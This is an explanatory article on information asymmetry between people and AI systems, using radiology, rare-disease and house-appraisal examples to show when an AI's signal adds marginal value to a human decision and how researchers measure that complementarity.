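# Information asymmetry between humans and AI, and when it improves joint decisions

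## What it means for a person and an AI to hold different information

Information asymmetry between a person and an AI is a difference in what the two can observe about the same decision. Economists, computer scientists and medical researchers study it because AI systems now advise people on diagnoses, bail and property prices, often using different information from the people they advise. Much of this research treats the difference as a possible advantage, because a person and an AI that each have information the other lacks might decide better together than either could alone.

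### A radiologist and an image classifier

A chest X-ray may show an opacity, a pale patch where healthy lung would look dark. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) explain in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that the patch could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, especially if the patient's history includes a persistent cough. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely, because the patch could be blood. The radiologist can read the history, but CheXpert, the AI in their study, has no access to it. CheXpert is a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, and it turns an image into a probability for each of fourteen conditions. Adding histories to its training data would be laborious, because US privacy rules require someone to review the text by hand first.

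The history is contextual information, meaning information about the particular case that one party has and the other does not. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, reviewed 20 studies, 16 of them on accuracy, and concluded that clinical information generally makes readings more accurate. In one of the studies, eight readers assessed 109 X-rays with and without the history. Their score rose from 0.75 without it to 0.84 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But five readers of 247 chest X-rays did no better with the history, and in a study of CT scans, three of the five reports written from incorrect clinical information became less accurate.

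In decision theory, the state is the unknown fact that a decision depends on, here whether the patient has cancer. A signal is any observation that carries information about the state, such as the X-ray, the cough, or the AI's prediction once the radiologist has read it. The loss is a number that measures how bad a decision turned out. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a correct decision has zero loss, while a false alarm and a missed disease each have their own loss. The radiologist should order a follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss.

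Suppose 100 patients have similar opacities and 20 of them have cancer. Half of the 100 have a persistent cough. Only 2 of those 50 have cancer, compared with 18 of the 50 without a cough. If a needless follow-up counts as a loss of 1 and a missed cancer as a loss of 9, follow-up makes sense when the odds of cancer are above 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Based on the image alone, every patient has a 20% chance of cancer, so all 100 get a follow-up, and the 80 without cancer produce a total loss of 80. With the history, the probability falls to 4% for patients with a cough and rises to 36% for the others. Following up only the patients without a cough produces 32 needless follow-ups and 2 missed cancers, for a total loss of 32 + (2 × 9) = 50.

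Both sets of probabilities in this example are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the event occurs. A fifth of the patients given a 20% probability have cancer, as do one in 25 of those given 4%. So a radiologist and an AI can give different probabilities for the same patient and both be calibrated. Calibration is a weak guide to how much a forecaster knows, because someone who ignored the history could also be calibrated.

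In the example I could simply count patients. Usually nobody has the counts, and the radiologist has to work out what two signals mean together from what each means separately. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, take a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not, so a flag is 70 times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

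- Before any flag, the odds are 1 to 999.
- After one flag they are 70 to 999, a probability of 6.5%.
- After two flags they are 4,900 to 999, a probability of 83.1%.

One flag might justify only another test, while two could justify treatment. But multiplying the odds by 70 twice is valid only if the flags are conditionally independent, meaning that among sick people, and separately among healthy people, one flag doesn't change the probability of the other. If the doctor and the AI are both reacting to the same shadow on the same image, the flags aren't independent. In the extreme case, the AI flags exactly the patients the doctor flags, so the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%.

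### Different inputs and different processing

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) split a decision into input, processing and output. When a person and an AI reach different decisions, either they had different information (information asymmetry) or one processed the same information better than the other (capability asymmetry).

Information asymmetry can favour either side. A radiologist can talk to the patient, unlike a system that analyses the pixels of a scan. In a car, the driving assistant may have the advantage because it can use readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, which the driver can't access. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where people have additional contextual knowledge, which would exclude the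 lidar example.

People and AI models also differ in capability, and each has advantages. People can learn a task after a few trials, while AI models need large amounts of data, but models process more material faster and can detect smaller variations in it.

Information and capability are hard to separate in practice. Hemmer and colleagues count the many cases in an AI's training set as information that the radiologist lacks, but they also trace capability asymmetry to relationships that models infer from training data. One rough test is to imagine giving both parties the same complete file on the patient. If their answers then converge, the difference was one of information; otherwise, it was at least partly one of capability. By this test, CheXpert's training counts as capability, since the file would not include X-rays of 65,240 other people. Amin and colleagues avoid the question by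 letting the AI's signal summarise everything it draws on, including textbooks and historical records.

The idea that an observer may know something a formula leaves out is much older than these systems. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should abandon the forecast. The formula may work well on ordinary evenings, but broken legs are too rare for it to include. This "broken leg" case is extreme because a single fact overrides the forecast, whereas a cough would only shift the odds. Meehl did not mean it as a general licence to overrule formulas, which mostly did as well as clinicians or better in the studies he reviewed.

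### Better than the person, or better than both

*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) lists different input as a potential source of better joint decisions. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that one should not assume a person and a model complement each other just because they are paired, and should identify the concrete source of any expected gain.

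The usual standard for success is complementary performance. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, defined it as team accuracy above that of either the human or the AI working alone. In terms of average loss:

L(team) < min{L(person), L(AI)}

This property either holds or does not, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes, and the team can reach an answer that neither party first proposed. For example, a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer might pool their information and correctly conclude that the tumour is benign.

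Improving on the unaided person is a lower bar, often called augmentation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe experiments that show the gap between the two standards. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same across tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
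| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI raised people's accuracy on hotel reviews by 14 percentage points, but the AI alone would have been more accurate. Only the bird task showed complementary performance. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The hotel pattern is the more typical one. Across 106 experiments, the 2024 meta-analysis found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked at newer studies, all using generative AI, and found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better of the two by 0.35. The 0.35 figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955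 results, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself.

These averages are little help in understanding information asymmetry, because the 2024 analysis compared experiments by type of task, relative accuracy, explanations and several other features, but not by whether the person had information the AI lacked. Augmentation also remains the right standard where law or ethics rules out leaving the decision to the AI.

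### The argument and its two conclusions

The case for drawing on different information rests on four premises:

1. Difference: each side has information the other lacks.
2. Relevance: that information changes the best decision, given what the other side already knows.
3. Compatibility: it is possible to combine the two sets of information correctly.
4. Worth: the gain exceeds the cost of obtaining and combining them.

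Information is relevant only if it can change a decision, so correlation with the state is not enough. If the loss from a missed cancer in the invented example rose from 9 to 99, follow-up would make sense above a probability of 1%, and every patient would get it, with or without a cough. The history would be as informative about cancer as before, but it would no longer change any decision. Formal work measures relevance by a signal's marginal value, which is how much the signal can reduce expected loss for someone who already has another signal.

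Complementary performance also requires that the human and the AI each add something to the other's judgment. If the history improves on the AI's prediction but the prediction adds nothing for a radiologist who has read the history and the image, the radiologist alone does as well as the pair. In the opening case, the radiologist sees both the history and the X-ray, while CheXpert sees only the X-ray, so CheXpert's contribution can only come from features of the image that the radiologist overlooks or misjudges.

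A person's information and an AI's can be incompatible even when both are useful. They may concern slightly different states, as when an AI estimates whether a condition is present today and the patient's notes describe last month. The person may not know how reliable the AI is. Both may also rely partly on the same evidence, an overlap that the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues failed to take into account.

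Whether further information is worth having depends on the time, money or attention needed to obtain or read it. Agarwal and colleagues treat an additional AI prediction as free and a radiologist's time as costly, so consulting a radiologist may not be worthwhile when the AI is very confident. In the study of 247 chest X-rays that Castillo and colleagues reviewed, readers took only 6.5 seconds longer on average when they had the patient's history, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

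People draw two conclusions from these premises. The weak one is that we should use the differences that exist. Agarwal and colleagues argue in their introduction that if radiologists hold valuable information that the AI does not use, it would be desirable to use that information by having the AI assist them instead of automating the decision. They treat the gap as a fact about present-day hospitals and make no claim about whether it should last.

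Some researchers recommend deliberately keeping or creating differences between people and AI. Hemmer and colleagues advise managers to train AI models to excel where people fail, rather than to mimic human experts, and to invest in preserving human knowledge that AI does not cover. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, similarly argue for reducing overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In their model, training an AI to supply information the person lacks can raise the team's accuracy even if the AI alone becomes no more accurate.

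The two conclusions have different implications once a hospital can give CheXpert's successor the patient's history. The weak conclusion doesn't address whether the hospital should do so. The strong one could mean withholding the history so that the radiologist still has something separate to contribute, or training the AI on the kinds of images that radiologists misread. Withholding the history leaves the AI with less information, while the new training adds to what the pair can use, so an argument for one is not necessarily an argument for the other.

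## When a second source of information adds value

The relevance premise holds if one side's information can still improve the decision for someone who already has the other side's. Amin and colleagues turn this condition into a quantity. They start from L₀, the lowest expected loss that a decision-maker can achieve without any signal, by taking the same action in every case. The value of a signal S is the most that it can take off that loss:

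v(S) = L₀ − lowest expected loss using S

Call the person's signal H and the AI's signal A, and write v(A, H) for the value of having both. The marginal value of the AI's signal is then

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

In the invented X-ray example, the total loss for 100 patients was 80 with the image alone and 50 with the image and the history. The history therefore had a marginal value of 30, or 0.3 per patient. When the loss for a missed cancer was set to 99, the history changed no decision, so its marginal value was zero.

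These definitions assume someone uses the signals perfectly, so v(A | H) is the most a real doctor can gain from the AI. Complementary performance requires both v(A | H) and v(H | A) to be above zero.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker

Neither marginal value can be negative, because anyone who receives a second signal can ignore it and do as well as before. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) generalizes this idea. An experiment here is any observation whose result depends on the state. One experiment is more informative than another if, for any set of actions and losses, a person using it can achieve every pattern of expected losses achievable with the other. By this definition, the doctor's and the AI's signals together are more informative than the doctor's alone.

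Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof, which he credits to a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, although the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. The X-ray example is enough to follow it. With a loss of 9 for a missed cancer and 1 for a needless follow-up, the total losses are:

| Group | Follow up everyone | Follow up nobody |
| --- | --- | --- |
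| 50 patients with a cough, 2 of them with cancer | 48 | 18 |
| 50 patients without a cough, 18 of them with cancer | 32 | 162 |
| All 100 patients | 80 | 180 |

A radiologist who hasn't read the histories has to pick one column for everybody, and the better column totals 80. With the histories, the radiologist can pick the smaller number in each row, for a total of 18 + 32 = 50. Picking the smallest number in each row can never give a larger total than picking one column for all the rows. The totals are equal only when one column is best in every row, and then the information couldn't have changed the decision.

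According to Skyrms, the proof assumes that the information is free and that getting it doesn't change the state. Lighting a match to check that it's dry violates the second assumption, because it uses up the match. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker will update correctly and then choose the best action, and knows this in advance. A "compulsive loser" who updates correctly but then picks the worst option would have good reason to avoid information. Ordinary people can also fail this condition by double-counting evidence they share with an AI, which is how an informative AI can make their decisions worse.

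Blackwell's ranking also leaves many pairs of signals unranked. For example, a doctor who rarely raises a false alarm may be the better source when deciding on surgery, while an AI that rarely misses a case may be better when deciding on a blood test. The question of which one knows more may then have no answer until someone specifies the decision.

### Complements and substitutes

The AI's signal can be worth less or more to someone who already has the person's signal than to someone who has neither. If v(A | H) is smaller than v(A), the two signals are substitutes, and their joint value is less than the sum of their separate values. If it is larger, they are complements. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, illustrate both with a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each is probably less useful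 once the commuter has the other. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because neither predicts rain well alone, but rain is likely when the two are close.

Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, set a stricter standard. In every decision problem, each signal must become more valuable (for complements) or less valuable (for substitutes) when the other is available. Chen and Waggoner, like Amin and colleagues, define the terms for one decision problem at a time. They have good reason to, because they prove that two signals can be substitutes in every decision problem only in nearly trivial cases, where at least some of the time either signal alone reveals everything that both would.

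Some pairs of information sources are complements in every decision problem, and two random bits are the simplest case. Suppose the person sees the result of one fair coin toss, the AI sees the result of another, and the state is whether the two results differ. A wrong guess about the state gives a loss of 1, so the expected loss without any information is 1/2. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of a difference at 50%, so the expected loss stays at 1/2 and v(H) = v(A) = 0. Seeing both coins reveals the state, so v(A, H) = 1/2. Because v(H) = 0, the marginal value of the AI's information, v(A | H), is also 1/2.

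An analyst who chose signals by how well each one predicts the state on its own would discard both coins. The example also bears on compatibility, because the person and the AI learn nothing if they exchange only their probabilities. Each would report 50% whatever their coin showed, so they have to tell each other what they saw.

Few medical signals are worthless by themselves in this way, but some come close. In the rare-disease example of Amin and colleagues, one flag raised the probability of disease only to 6.5%, while two independent flags raised it to 83.1%. The value of the second flag depends on the decision being made. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of a million are sick, and there are two decisions to make. The first is whether to give a harsh treatment. Here, treating a healthy person is as bad as missing a sick one, so treatment makes sense above a probability of 50%. The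 second is whether to run a cheap further test, which makes sense above 1%.

| Expected loss per million people | Harsh treatment | Cheap test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from missing one sick person | 1 | 99 |
| Loss from acting on one healthy person | 1 | 1 |
| Total loss with no flags | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Total loss with one party's flags | 1,000 | 39,690 |
| Total loss with both parties' flags | 610 | 28,790 |
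| Value of the AI's flags alone | 0 | 59,310 |
| Marginal value of the AI's flags | 390 | 10,900 |

Treating everyone flagged by one party would mean treating 700 sick people and 9,990 healthy ones. Treating nobody is better, so one party's flags have no value alone for the treatment decision. Treating only the people whom both parties flag would mean treating 490 sick people and about 100 healthy ones, which reduces the loss to 610. The two parties' flags are complements here, and a hospital that tested the AI alone would conclude that it was useless for this decision.

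For the cheap test, one flag is enough to justify testing. Adding the AI's flags to the doctor's still helps, because testing everyone with at least one flag reduces missed cases from 300 to 90. But most of the gain came from the first set of flags, so in this case the same AI, with the same error rates, is a substitute for the doctor.

So conditionally independent signals can be either complements or substitutes. Chen and Waggoner prove that they are always substitutes under log loss, which penalises a forecaster more the less probability they gave to what actually happened. Under squared error, they can be complements. In Chen and Waggoner's counterexample, a state has a 90% prior probability and two signals are each right 80% of the time. One contrary signal lowers the probability to 69%, which still favours the original guess, while two lower it to 36%. As with the rare disease, the prior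 is strong enough that overturning it takes both signals.

A very good AI can also have a marginal value close to zero. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of v(A | H) to v(A) can take any value from zero upwards. Their example at the low end is an AI that summarises an X-ray the expert has already read. The summary may be valuable to someone who can't read X-rays, but it adds almost nothing for the expert.

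### Evidence that both sides partly share

Most pairs fall between these extremes because the person and the AI share some evidence and each have some of their own. In earlier statistical work, Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) examined how a decision-maker should combine the opinions of experts whose information overlaps. Amin and colleagues build a model of overlapping information for a person and an AI.

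The state Y is now a number, such as the price a house will fetch, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. There are many cues about Y, each equal to Y plus a normally distributed random error, and the errors are independent. The person sees some of the cues and averages them into H, while the AI sees some and averages them into A. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Precisions of independent cues add up, so an average of ten equally precise cues is ten times as precise as one of them. The precisions of H and A are τ(H) and τ(A).

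Overlap then becomes a ratio, the overlap coefficient λ:

λ = number of cues both have seen / number of cues the AI has seen

Amin and colleagues prove that the AI's average splits into a repeated part and a new part:

A = λH + (1 − λ)A(new)

Someone who knows H can predict the repeated part, λH, without consulting the AI. A(new) is a separate estimate of Y whose error is independent of the error in H. Anyone who has both averages and knows λ can subtract λH from A, divide by 1 − λ, and obtain A(new), so having H and A is equivalent to having H and A(new). The precision of the new part is

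τ(new) = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ(A) − λ²/τ(H))

and the marginal value of the AI is the drop in expected squared error when that precision joins the person's:

v(A | H) = 1/(τ(0) + τ(H)) − 1/(τ(0) + τ(H) + τ(new))

Here τ(0) is the precision of what everybody knew before seeing any cues. The AI's own precision, τ(A), matters only through τ(new). When the overlap is zero, all of the AI's information is new, so τ(new) equals τ(A).

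### Ten cues each

Suppose an appraiser and an AI each estimate a house price from ten cues, with nothing useful known beforehand. Each cue has a precision of 1, which in this example corresponds to a typical error of $100,000. Either of them alone then has a precision of 10 and a typical error of about $31,600. What they achieve together depends on the overlap and on what they exchange:

| Evidence | What they combine | Precision | Typical error |
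| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shared cues | Cues or averages | 20 | $22,400 |
| Five shared cues | All the raw cues | 15 | $25,800 |
| Five shared cues | Only the two averages | 13.3 | $27,400 |

Precision falls from 20 to 15 because the pair has 15 different cues instead of 20. It falls further, to 13.3, because combining the two averages gives the shared cues too much weight. The two averages are equally precise, so the best way to combine them is to take the midpoint. Each shared cue went into both averages, so it gets a weight of 1/10 in the midpoint, while each unshared cue gets 1/20. All 15 cues are equally precise, so each should get 1/15. The variance of the midpoint is 5 × (1/10)² + 10 × (1/20)² = 0.075, a precision of 13.3, whereas equal weights would give a variance of 1/15, a precision of 15.

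The formula gives the same answer. With λ = 1/2, the new part has a precision of 0.25/(0.1 − 0.025) = 3.3. The five cues that only the AI saw have a combined precision of 5, but the appraiser can extract only 3.3 of that from the AI's average.

Choosing different weights for the two averages doesn't help. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that any weight on a forecast applies equally to its private and its shared information. Putting more weight on the AI's average would bring its five new cues closer to their correct weight, but would take weight away from the appraiser's five. The paper also finds that deliberately putting too much weight on shared information can be right if that is the only way to give private information enough. The midpoint does this, giving each shared cue 1.5 times the weight it should have.

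An appraiser who kept the ten original readings and knew which five the AI had also used could avoid the loss. Ten times the AI's average is the sum of its ten readings. Subtracting the five shared readings leaves the sum of the five new ones, which restores the precision to 15. The loss of 1.7 therefore comes from not knowing which readings the AI used.

The loss from shared cues grows as more sources of the same kind are added. Suppose further AIs join, each with the same five shared cues and five of its own. The precision of the combined averages rises from 13.3 with two sources to 15 with three and 16 with four. Ten sources hold 55 different cues between them, but their combined averages have a precision of only 18.2. However many sources are added, the precision cannot exceed 20, the level that two sources with no overlap achieve. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally, in *Limits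 for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

With three or more sources, the right weights also depend on which sources share information. If two AIs have read the same ten cues and the appraiser has read ten others, a simple average gives the AIs' evidence two thirds of the weight. The appraiser should get half and each AI a quarter. The method in *Partial Information Framework* (2015) likewise gives less weight to forecasters who share information and more to those whose information is unique.

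### What raises and lowers the marginal value

For an ideal decision-maker in the cue model, Amin and colleagues prove that the marginal value of the AI rises with the AI's precision and falls with overlap and with the person's precision, when only one of the three changes at a time. In practice, overlap may also change as AI systems improve. Variations on the appraisal example show how large these effects can be. The errors below are expected squared errors, scaled so that a single cue has an error of 1.

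| Case | Person's cues | AI's cues | Shared cues | Precision of new part | Error, person alone | Error, person with AI | Marginal value of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| Stronger AI | 10 | 16 | 8 | 6.7 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Less overlap | 10 | 10 | 2 | 6.7 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| More overlap | 10 | 10 | 8 | 1.1 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
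| More expert person | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.006 |

Reducing the shared cues from five to two helps the appraiser exactly as much as replacing the AI with one that reads 16 cues at the original overlap. Reducing the overlap may be easier for a developer who can't easily get more data.

The more expert appraiser gains only a quarter as much from the same AI, for two reasons. This appraiser starts with a smaller error, so there is less to remove. The new part is also less precise, because the five shared cues make up a smaller share of the appraiser's average, which makes that average a poorer guide to what the AI has repeated.

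These results depend on the person's and the AI's signals being substitutes, as they always are in this model. Cues only add precision, and squared error has no threshold that two signals could cross together when neither could alone. The result about expertise is reversed in the coin example. The AI's coin is worth nothing to someone who has seen nothing and 1/2 to someone who has seen the other coin, so the better-informed person gains more. I would therefore trust the model for evidence that accumulates, like comparable house sales, and much less for evidence where one fact determines how to read another.

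### Coverage of the evidence

Suppose the appraiser with ten cues can choose between two AIs. One reads 12 cues, nine of which the appraiser has also seen. The other reads six, all of them new to the appraiser.

| AI | Error, AI alone | Precision of new part | Error, appraiser with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 cues, 9 shared | 0.083 | 2.3 | 0.081 |
| 6 cues, none shared | 0.167 | 6.0 | 0.063 |

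The AI with 12 cues is more accurate than the appraiser, whose error alone is 0.100, and the AI with six cues is much less accurate. Anyone choosing by a benchmark would pick the AI with 12 cues, but the appraiser does considerably better with the AI that has six. Amin and colleagues likewise conclude that benchmarks measure v(A), while the value of assistance depends on v(A | H). An AI can raise its benchmark score by getting better at what its users already know.

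The benchmark would be a safe guide if the appraiser's evidence were independent of both AIs' evidence, given the true price, but the nine shared cues violate that condition. Blackwell proved that if adding noise to one experiment's results can reproduce another's, the first remains at least as good as the second after each is combined with a third experiment that is independent of both. With independent evidence, the AI with the more precise estimate would therefore also be the better partner for the appraiser.

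In all of these examples, the gain comes from how much of the available evidence the pair covers, not from difference by itself. Suppose only 20 cues exist and the AI can read all of them, including the appraiser's ten. The overlap is 1/2, and the pair has a precision of 20, the same as when they had ten cues each and shared none. Hiding the appraiser's ten cues from the AI would reduce the overlap to zero, but the pair's precision would still be 20. The precision of the AI alone would fall from 20 to 10, so the appraiser would become necessary to reach 20.

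Having different information helps when the human and the AI can each use only a limited number of cues. If 20 cues bear on a house's value, and the appraiser has time for ten and the AI has data on ten, they do best by dividing the 20 between them, because every cue they both use leaves another that neither uses. An appraiser with spare time should therefore inspect the house for damp rather than recheck the sales records that the AI has already used.

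Two parties may get different information from the same record, contrary to what that advice assumes. *Partial Information Framework* treats people who judge the same pictures as having different information if they attend to different things in them. Similarly, an appraiser who notices that one of the recorded sales was between relatives adds new information, even though the AI has already read the same file.

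## How to measure what each side could add

The appraisal examples assumed that someone had counted the cues on each side. A hospital has no such count, but it does have records of what the doctors decided, what the AI predicted and what later happened to the patients. Researchers have developed several ways to use such records to test whether one side has anything to add to the other, and these methods can give different answers on the same data.

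### Counting the errors a partner could correct

Hemmer and colleagues compare the team with whichever party does better alone. Their complementarity potential (CP) is that party's average loss, and their complementarity effect (CE) is the part of the loss that the team removes:

CP = min{L(person), L(AI)}

CE = min{L(person), L(AI)} − L(team)

A team has complementary performance when CE is above zero. In their example, a person and an AI each answer the same 25 questions. The AI gets 13 wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and they are both wrong on five:

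| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person right | 2 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 5 |

The AI is the better party, so the potential is its 13 errors. A team that always knew whom to believe would avoid eight of them, which Hemmer and colleagues call the inherent potential. The other five are the collaborative potential, because avoiding them requires an answer that neither party gave. The same split applies to losses of any size. When the AI is better overall, the inherent potential is the average of max{0, loss(AI) − loss(person)} across cases, and the collaborative potential is the average of the smaller of the two losses.

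Suppose the team makes nine errors. Its effect is 4, or 31% of the potential. It adopted the person's correct answer on three of the eight questions where only the person was right, and found the correct answer on three of the five that both had got wrong. But it also got two questions wrong that the AI alone got right. This breakdown is the most useful part of the method, because ignoring the person's correct answers is a different problem from overruling the AI's.

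The complementarity potential is harder to interpret because it measures how far decisions fall short of perfect. In the earlier X-ray example, a radiologist who made the best possible use of the image and the history still had a total loss of 50 per 100 patients. The complementarity potential would be 50, even though a partner with the same image and history could not reduce that loss.

Two parties can't always achieve even the inherent potential. Suppose two people independently guess the results of fair coin tosses. Each is wrong half the time, and both are wrong on a quarter of the tosses. Always believing the right person would cut the error rate from 50% to 25%, so the inherent potential is 25 percentage points, but nothing in either guess indicates whom to believe. A large inherent potential shows that two parties err on different cases, which may be because they have different information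 or because they are both guessing.

### Estimating what a decision leaves out

Ziyang Guo and colleagues, in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, compare decisions with the best that anyone could achieve using the information available at the time. Their measure is close to the marginal value of information, but they start from a party's recorded decisions instead of everything that party observed. They reason that any information people use should eventually show up as variation in their decisions. For a signal V and recorded decisions D, the agent-complementary information value (ACIV) is, in terms of loss:

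ACIV(V; D) = lowest expected loss using D − lowest expected loss using D and V

Estimating it requires past cases with a known decision, signal and outcome:

1. Fit a model that predicts the state from the decision alone.
2. Fit a second model that predicts the state from the decision and the signal.
3. For each case, choose the action with the lowest expected loss according to each model.
4. Using the true outcomes, subtract the average loss of the second set of actions from that of the first.

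The models need testing on cases not used to fit them, because otherwise the second model could look better just by fitting noise. For the two people guessing coin tosses, the true ACIV is zero, since neither person's guesses help predict the results.

With the AI's predictions as V and the doctor's decisions as D, the calculation measures what the AI could add to the doctor. Swapping them shows what the doctor could add to the AI. Guo and colleagues made both measurements for five image models and radiologists' reports on chest X-rays, using blood tests to determine which patients had heart dysfunction. Every model's predictions contained information that the radiologists' decisions did not reflect, worth at least 20% of the total available. The reports also added information to every model's predictions.

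But the reports were free text, and a rule-based program had reduced each one to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". If a radiologist wrote that the heart looked slightly enlarged, that detail could be lost, and the AI would then get credit for information the radiologist already had. Any yes-or-no decision creates the same problem, because it doesn't show how close the doctor came to deciding the other way.

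A high ACIV also doesn't prove that the person lacked access to the signal. Guo and colleagues analysed an earlier study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved the human judgments more than it would have improved the AI's predictions, even though people could see the flicker. By the definitions used here, that is a difference in capability. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value. People's own judgments contained about 15%, which rose to only about 30% after they had seen the AI's predictions.

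The estimate also depends on the model used to calculate it. When Guo and colleagues estimated the information value of the same chest X-rays with three kinds of model, they got 0.086 with linear regression, 0.108 with gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees) and 0.076 with a neural network. They prove that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, poor calibration can lower the estimate by at most twice the model's calibration error. For gradient boosting, this limit is 0.052, almost half of its estimate.

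That guarantee doesn't cover information the model doesn't pick up. A model that gave every patient the average probability would be perfectly calibrated, but the estimated value of the X-rays would be zero. A low ACIV may therefore reflect a weak model. A high ACIV on new cases is better evidence, provided the model based on decisions alone is also good.

### An experiment with disguised features

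To test whether ACIV predicts which AI will help people more, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person valued 12 houses alone and then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. Everyone saw six features of each house. Two of them, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, were labelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and shown on altered scales, so people could make little use of them.

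One AI used all six features, with noise added to make it about as accurate as the second AI, which used only the four features that people could understand. Their average errors were 14.3% and 14.5% of the price, so they would have scored about equally on a benchmark, but their ACIVs were 4.6 and 2.0 percentage points.

Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw a SHAP explanation, a standard method that divides a prediction among its inputs. For instance, it might show that a house's age lowered the prediction by $7,500. A third group saw SHAP with highlighting from a new method, ILIV-SHAP. This method measures how much a particular prediction adds to a human estimate, then divides that added value among the features by comparing it with and without each one. Guo and colleagues had collected the human estimates beforehand. The interface highlighted the features that accounted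 for most of the added value.

The table shows how far the average error fell after people saw the AI's prediction, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | SHAP | SHAP and ILIV-SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI with all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI with four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

People improved most when they used the AI with more to add and saw the highlighting. With that AI, they did significantly better with ILIV-SHAP than with SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). Without the highlighting, people improved slightly more with the AI that had less to add. Across all three conditions, the averages for the two AIs were 6.24 and 5.96, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.555).

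So ACIV alone did not reliably identify the more helpful AI. People seem to have needed guidance on where the AI's extra information lay, and the highlighting came with a smaller improvement when the AI had little extra information. The improvements are larger than the ACIVs because ACIV assumes that systematic errors in people's estimates have already been corrected, but the participants' first estimates still contained them.

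Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept because they created the complementary information themselves by disguising two features. They also analyzed existing data on four other tasks, where the ranking by ACIV only partly matched the ranking by improvement. The art task had both the highest ACIV and the largest improvement, but people improved more on the cities task (ACIV 0.092) than on the census task (ACIV 0.115).

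### Patients who look identical to an algorithm

A doctor's decisions may add information to an AI's predictions only because the AI makes poor use of its own data. In that case, retraining the AI could remove the doctor's advantage. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test for whether human decisions contain information that no algorithm could extract from the AI's inputs.

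Comparing the two sides' accuracy would not show what each could add, because the less accurate side can still contribute, as in the appraisal examples. An expert may see more than an algorithm does but use that information too crudely to match the algorithm's accuracy.

The test instead uses pairs of cases with identical inputs. If the expert has no information beyond these inputs, swapping the two predictions should not make them less accurate on average. The hypothesis is that the outcome Y and the expert's prediction are independent given the inputs X. The researchers swap the predictions in each pair with probability one half, calculate the expert's total loss, and repeat this many times. If the real predictions almost always have a lower loss than the shuffled ones, the hypothesis is probably false.

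Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors hospitalised 86% of the patients, although only about 42% of all patients later had an outcome that justified it. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score based on nine patient characteristics, did at least as well overall. Hospitalising everyone with a score above 1 would have been the right decision for 60% of patients, while the doctors were right for 55%. This rule would have hospitalised 98% of the patients who needed it, compared with 99% for the doctors.

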